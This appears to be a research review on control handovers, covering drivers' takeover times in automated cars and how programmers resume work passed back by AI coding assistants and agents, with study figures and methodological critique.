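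People needed about 3 seconds to place the cars in the right lanes, about 7 to get the number of cars right and up to 12 to judge their distances. Their estimates of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. This order makes sense because people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. Two groups saw clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times, so the gains did not come from easier traffic in the longer clips.

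Drivers take longest to learn the relative speeds of other cars, but they need this before changing lanes to judge whether the car behind is catching up. The drivers in Gold's experiment had 2 to 4 seconds to choose between braking and changing lanes. In that time, they could have had at best a rough idea of which lanes were occupied.

A real takeover could need more or less time than the clips suggest. Drivers have to steer while they look around, which leaves less attention for the traffic. But they can ignore a distant car behind them, while people in the experiment had to remember every car. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a test closer to driving, in which people took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a hidden hazard. Lu and colleagues report that these people needed at least 8 seconds to become as good at detecting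 a possible pedestrian as people who had been driving all along.

The table puts the stages in order.

| Stage | Time | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| First deliberate braking or steering | 2.1–3.7 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Knows how many cars are nearby | About 7 s | Lu and colleagues |
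| Knows how far away they are | About 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Knows their relative speeds | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Steering settles | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues |

The times come from different people in different conditions, and Lu's times are measured from when the person first sees the road, not from when a takeover request sounds. Even so, the first deliberate input clearly comes early in the recovery.

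### Handovers without time pressure

Most takeover experiments end in an emergency, but many handovers on real roads will be routine, such as those before a motorway exit. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to switch control when nothing forces them to hurry. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph, and every 30 to 45 seconds a voice asked them to take control or give it back. The researchers told them to switch only when they felt it was safe. The thesis gives a fuller account of the experiment.

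Drivers took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control when they had been watching the road, and the same drivers took 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest takeover took nearly 26 seconds. Giving control to the car took a median of just over 4 seconds and a maximum of almost 24.

Some of the drivers who took a long time may have been able to react sooner but finished a sentence or waited for a gap in the traffic first. But Eriksson argues that designers should plan for nearly the whole range of drivers, because a warning that suits the median driver is too short for half of them.

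#### Steady in the lane but busy at the wheel

Eriksson also analysed the 20 seconds after each takeover. Drivers kept their place in the lane as well as they did on a fully manual drive, whether they had been reading or watching the road. However, their steering angle varied more than in manual driving for the whole 20 seconds. Eriksson suggests the drivers were working harder to stay in lane, or testing whether the car still handled as before.

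Eriksson attributes the good lane-keeping to the drivers' freedom to choose when to take over. That would fit the Army pilots' better understanding when they made the switches themselves, but the experiment had no group with forced handovers. Eriksson compares the results with those from other studies, but the drivers in those studies were on different roads and often had an obstacle ahead. Staying in lane on a motorway with moderate traffic may just be easier. The analysis also stopped at 20 seconds, when the drivers' steering was still unusual, so they too might have needed 40 seconds to settle.

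Self-paced handovers also rely on drivers to judge when they are ready. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people who felt they had enough time to take in the traffic placed the cars no more accurately than people who felt rushed. A driver may therefore take over when they feel ready and still not know what the surrounding cars are doing.

### What speeds up a takeover

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues includes comparisons between conditions within the same study, which avoid many of the differences in simulators, roads and instructions between studies.

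| Comparison within a study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter warning | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request only* | 1.41 s faster |
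| Request the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take over more slowly after a longer warning because they have less need to hurry. Holding a phone or tablet slows them just as much, but because the device gets in their way. An engineer who judged a system only by takeover time would conclude that both were harmful and might shorten the warning, which Gold's experiment suggests would make the driving worse.

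Takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average takeover was slower (correlation 0.82). A new display or activity that adds a second to the average is therefore likely to add more than a second for the slowest drivers, who are most likely to run out of time.

### Practice and the cost of each switch

Practice made drivers 1.00 second faster on the second takeover. In some of these studies they met the same scenario twice, so they may have learned what was about to happen as well as how to take over. An earlier emergency could also make drivers faster. Eriksson's thesis describes an experiment by Payre and others in which drivers with 30 seconds' warning took 8.7 seconds to take over on one occasion and 6.8 seconds on another, which followed an emergency with only 2 seconds' warning. The emergency may have left them more alert.

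Practice complicates tests of how often control should change. Drivers who take over ten times in an hour get more practice than those who take over twice, so they may become quicker even if each switch disrupts their driving just as much. If researchers measure only takeover time, frequent switching will look beneficial.

The limited evidence suggests that practice shortens the first reaction more than the recovery that follows. Merat's drivers had taken part in two earlier studies of automation in the same simulator and practised for another 25 minutes before this one, but they still needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle. Merat and colleagues saw the same pattern in the later manual minutes of the drive but give no figures, so there could have been some improvement. Eriksson's drivers took over about 12 times per drive, and their steering was still busier than normal. But that result combines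 all the takeovers, so the last ones may have gone better than the first.

Researchers could isolate the cost of switching by training drivers until their takeovers stop getting faster, then assigning them to different cycle lengths with the same manual interval. They would also need to compare each minute after a handback with the same minute of an uninterrupted manual drive, because drivers get tired or bored as well as more skilled.

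#### How long the car has been driving

Taking over might be harder after longer periods of automation, but Zhang and colleagues could not test this because many papers did not report how long the car had been driving itself. Inferring the effect by comparing experiments is risky. Gold's drivers took over after about 14 minutes of automation and Eriksson's after less than one minute, yet Gold's reacted faster, almost certainly because they were about to hit something.

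In *Engaging with highly automated driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson (2014) found that one minute of automation did not seem to affect simple driving tasks after a takeover request. This suggests that a very short automated interval may do little harm to basic control, but they did not determine how long an interval has to be before it does harm. They still advised keeping drivers involved until there is a good way to restore their awareness.

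### Adding short spells of manual driving

Merat's experiment could have shown whether short spells of manual driving prepare people for a later takeover, but the paper doesn't report the results that would show this. Two of the drives included minutes of manual driving, and on a third the car drove itself for almost the whole distance. All three ended with a blockage that forced the driver to take over and move to the only free lane. If the drivers who had steered for one minute in every seven had handled the blockage better, that would have been good evidence for regular manual intervals. The paper reports no results for the blockage and compares only the first handback on the two drives with manual minutes.

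If steering takes 40 seconds to settle after drivers take back control, they spend two-thirds of a one-minute manual interval recovering. To keep recovery to a tenth of the manual time, the interval would have to last almost seven minutes, longer than the six minutes of automation before it.

The 20 seconds of normal driving may not be the only useful part of a manual minute, because a driver who is struggling to regain control is at least paying attention. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, people checked their instruments more often after flying by hand for two minutes at a time. None of the driving experiments measured whether a manual minute similarly made drivers watch the road more closely after the car took over again.

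A regular schedule lets drivers anticipate each handback, but in the meta-analysis this saved only about half a second. Merat and colleagues doubted that regular handbacks were a practical way to keep drivers involved, and recommended research into better ways of telling them when to take over.

### Takeovers on real roads

Eriksson repeated the self-paced experiment with 12 people in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. They took over in a median of 3.1 seconds, about 1.5 seconds faster than in the simulator, although the slowest takeover took 15 seconds. The real danger may have made people quicker, but they also had a lever beside the steering wheel instead of a touchscreen in the centre of the car, and more experience with driver assistance.

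Eriksson found a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times on the road and in the simulator after sorting both sets from fastest to slowest. Two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly, even if they come from unrelated people. The thesis treats the correlation as strong evidence that simulators are realistic, but it shows only that the two sets have a similar shape, with many quick takeovers and a few very slow ones. It doesn't show that a simulator can predict how a given driver will behave.

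Reaction times in manufacturers' records are even shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. In a separate set of 272 events, described in Eriksson's thesis, Google's professional test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds. Test drivers watch for failures as their job, so their times show how quickly an attentive expert can react and are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been reading would.

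Some cars give even an expert far too little warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis. A driver could keep the car in its lane only by noticing the problem before the request came.

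### How much warning to give

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

Earlier studies recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover time in those studies was 2.65 seconds, and subtracting takeover times from the recommended warning times leaves an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. A typical recommendation therefore gives the driver more than twice as long for the manoeuvre as for the first reaction. A car that detects its driver is holding a tablet could predict a slower takeover and warn the driver sooner.

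Liang and colleagues also argue that a warning can be too long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. One study they cite found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. In another study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. They hypothesize that results improve as the warning gets longer and then slowly decline, but they have not measured where the peak is.

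How much warning a driver needs also depends on what they have to do. About 7 seconds may be enough to steer around an obstacle. In 2013 the US road safety agency wrote that drivers of Level 3 cars should have a "sufficiently comfortable transition time", without giving a number, and Merat and colleagues suggested that about 40 seconds might qualify. At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 metres in 7 seconds and 1.3 kilometres in 40. It can give 40 seconds' warning of a motorway exit or roadworks already on its map, but not of a crash that its sensors have only just detected.

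## Passing work back and forth with AI assistants

Unlike a driver taking back control of a car, a programmer taking work back from an AI assistant rarely has to act within seconds, because the code stays as the assistant left it. But the programmer has to read and understand the code before continuing, which can take far longer than looking up at the road.

That reading is separate from the re-entry cost. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an assistant writes 300 lines of code that take 30 minutes to check, and that the programmer needs one minute to get back into the work after each handback. If the assistant returns everything at once, the programmer spends 31 minutes. If it returns the code in ten pieces, the programmer spends 40 minutes, because the reading still takes 30 but there are ten re-entries. But smaller pieces let the programmer catch a mistake in the first piece before the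 assistant builds the other nine on it.

Researchers have measured reading time, waiting time and people's opinions of being interrupted, but they have hardly measured the one minute in this example, which is the only part that grows with the number of switches.

### Assistants that step in unasked

Most assistants wait for a request. For *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built one that could also act without being asked. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, with up to 30 minutes and a different version of the assistant for each. The first version only answered requests. The second also sent messages and changed code unprompted. The third did the same, and also showed where it was working with a visible cursor and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

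The assistant could step in when a student finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines or wrote a comment. It could also step in after a student kept code selected for 15 seconds or did nothing for 30. Of the 398 logged interventions, students used 53%, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. An intervention counted as disruptive only if the student turned to it, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. A helpful suggestion that broke the student's concentration did not count, so 12% probably understates how often the assistant interrupted students.

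| Average | Only when asked | Unasked | Unasked, with visible cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Rated disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Rated awareness of the assistant's actions (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Students read the assistant's responses faster when it could step in unasked. Pu and colleagues suggest that well-timed help was easier to understand, but many of the unasked messages only acknowledged that the student had finished some code, and those take little time to read. The researchers did not separately measure how long students took to resume their own work after reading. Total time per program averaged just under 17 minutes and did not differ reliably between versions, so any time gained or lost was too small to detect.

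Disruption ratings fell from 4.6 to 3.8 with the visible cursor and attached conversations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the reduction as significant.

The timing of an intervention seems to have mattered. Debugging accounted for 26% of all exchanges with the assistant but only 7% of disruptions, perhaps because a student who has just run a program is ready for comments on it. The researchers also thought that students were especially easy to disrupt while writing planned code, but their figures don't support this, since that stage had 38% of the exchanges and 33% of the disruptions.

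The 30-second idle trigger worked badly. Students said they were often thinking hard when they stopped typing, but the designers had assumed that their mental workload was low at those moments. An adaptive cockpit system could also underestimate a pilot's workload if it based the estimate on how much the pilot was doing.

### More frequent suggestions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, came closer to testing how often an assistant should step in. Each of their 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also offered suggestions. While a student was idle, the standard version waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, and the "persistent" version waited only 5 seconds. The third version was the standard one with a preview of how a suggestion would change the student's code.

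| Version | Wait | Suggestions per set | Improvement in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 s | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 20 s | 3 | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 5 s | 5 | 12% | 47% |

All three versions reliably improved the students' programs compared with ordinary chat. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the students' code, which the ordinary assistant could not do, rather than from stepping in unasked. Students liked the persistent version reliably less than the other two, and some called it distracting or annoying. They opened more of its suggestions than of the standard version's (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though neither difference was statistically reliable.

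Something other than the shorter wait may have annoyed the students. The persistent version also showed more suggestions at a time and lacked some of the instructions that guided the standard version, so its suggestions may have been worse. Suggestions also differ from handovers, because no work changes hands until the student accepts one. No experiment with AI assistants found so far varies only the frequency of handovers.

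### Working alone after working with AI

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a single switch from AI-assisted work to working alone in four experiments with more than 3,500 people. Some participants used ChatGPT for a first task, such as drafting an email, and then did a second task without it, while others did both tasks alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

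People's intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20% when they moved to unaided work, according to the researchers' own summary, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *Research*. Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked alone throughout. Those who switched also felt more in control once they were working alone again.

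All of these are self-ratings. ChatGPT improved the first piece of work, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025), the second piece was in some cases slightly worse than the work of people who had never used AI. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the switch reduces people's enjoyment of their work than that it reduces the quality.

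The researchers advise companies to alternate AI-assisted and independent tasks, starting the day with demanding solo work. Starting solo avoids the switch from AI-assisted to solo work, which lowered motivation, but alternating afterward repeats that switch. The researchers tested neither schedule, and people may get used to switching.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured performance after a switch more directly. In the second of its three experiments, 585 people solved three easy fraction problems alone, then 11 more either alone or with GPT-5, and finally three alone. The GPT-5 group lost the assistant without warning before the last three. The other group lost a panel of old solutions at the same point, so both groups saw the screen change. The GPT-5 group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group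 solved 77%, a reliable difference. The GPT-5 group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The first experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants could pass that test with the assistant's help but not without it, so the comparison was unfair to the AI group.

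The 6-point gap in the second experiment may not be a cost of switching, although it resembles the automation deficit that researchers have looked for in flight tasks. One group had just practised on 11 problems, while the other could ask the assistant for the answers. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose how to use the assistant, although the groups had done about equally well on the first three problems.

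*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better alone afterwards, though the study's design could not show that their involvement was the reason. Similarly, the students Manzey and colleagues studied got worse only at the part of the job they had stopped doing.

Any difficulty in returning to unaided work should shrink between the first unaided problem and the third, whereas missing practice should hurt performance on all three. Liu and colleagues ran their statistical tests on the average of the three, so those tests can't separate the two explanations.

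### How often coding agents hand work back

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits the program until it finishes the task or stops for some other reason. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The sessions contain over 229,000 requests, or about 13 each.

The median turn by Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent in most of the logs, lasted about 20 seconds. Half of the automated intervals were therefore roughly as short as the 15- and 30-second ones that Scallen and colleagues gave their pilots. Nine turns in ten took less than 90 seconds, but one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. Baumann and colleagues do not report how long the developers spent reading or working after each turn, so the length of a full cycle is unknown.

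Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in about 4.5%. After 46% of requests, users corrected or rejected its work or reported that it had failed. Control therefore usually returns to the user when the agent stops work without asking a question. Getting more work right the first time could remove many more switches than combining the agent's questions would. The users in this sample were developers who adopted the tool early and worked on public projects, so others may use agents differently.

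#### Waiting for the agent

What people do during these intervals affects what they have to rebuild afterwards. In a study of waiting, *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a large technology company made video clips or small web applications with an agent. They did one task with only the agent's normal screen and the other with an added side chat, where they could ask questions and see decisions the agent was making. The median wait was a little over a minute in both cases.

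| Measure | Normal screen | With side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Median rating of fragmented attention (1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Median rating of mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

People who turned to other work kept checking on the agent, because it could finish or need them at any moment. Pu and colleagues argue that this differs from an ordinary interruption, in which someone leaves one task for another and the main drawback is the delay in resuming, called the resumption lag. These users were watching two things at once. The side chat made their attention feel less fragmented, but it gave them more to think about, and they rated the work as more demanding. Neither rating measures how hard it was to resume a task. Measuring time on other tabs also misses some distractions, since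 one participant stayed on the agent's page while using a phone.

In earlier interviews for the same study, one user described missing the end of a run "all the time", even while watching for it. This is a mode error, because the user thinks the agent is still working when neither of them is. A driver who made this mistake could crash, but the user only loses time.

#### How long people take to resume

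None of these studies timed how long people took to get back into their work after an agent returned it. The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected could show the gap between the end of one turn and the next request, but that gap would combine time spent reading and thinking with breaks such as lunch. Researchers could isolate the re-entry time by giving the same finished code to people who had been doing something else and to people who had stayed with the task, then comparing how soon each group made a correct next step.

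Measuring how long a task takes is even harder when one person runs several agents. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged its records of time spent on each task unreliable for developers who worked this way. A developer who reads one agent's code while waiting for another is spending that time on both tasks.

### Grouping an agent's questions

An agent could interrupt people less by asking its questions together. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked a client all their questions before writing any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one of the two AI models tested, 30 tasks succeeded only when all the questions came first, and 7 succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the figures were 29 and 3. The agents that could keep asking may have done worse because later answers repeatedly overturned their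 earlier decisions.

The comparison measures the quality of the software, not the burden on whoever answers the questions. It suggests that designers may be able to reduce interruptions by grouping questions at the start without making the software worse.

A coding agent can't ask every question before it starts a task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When instructions were ambiguous, 57% wanted the agent to check with them, which it can often do before it starts. But 65% wanted it to check before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and an agent may not discover that it needs to change such code until it is halfway through the task.

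Agents also stop to ask permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file. These requests briefly take control away from the agent, but people don't always pay attention to them. 64% of the developers surveyed said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who reviewed the agent's code carefully were about as likely to do this as the rest. Wu and colleagues did not ask how many requests people received, so the survey can't show whether people would answer more carefully if they got fewer.

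Most of the developers (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They most often gave those ratings to understanding and reviewing code they had not written, which takes effort even if the agent rarely hands it over.
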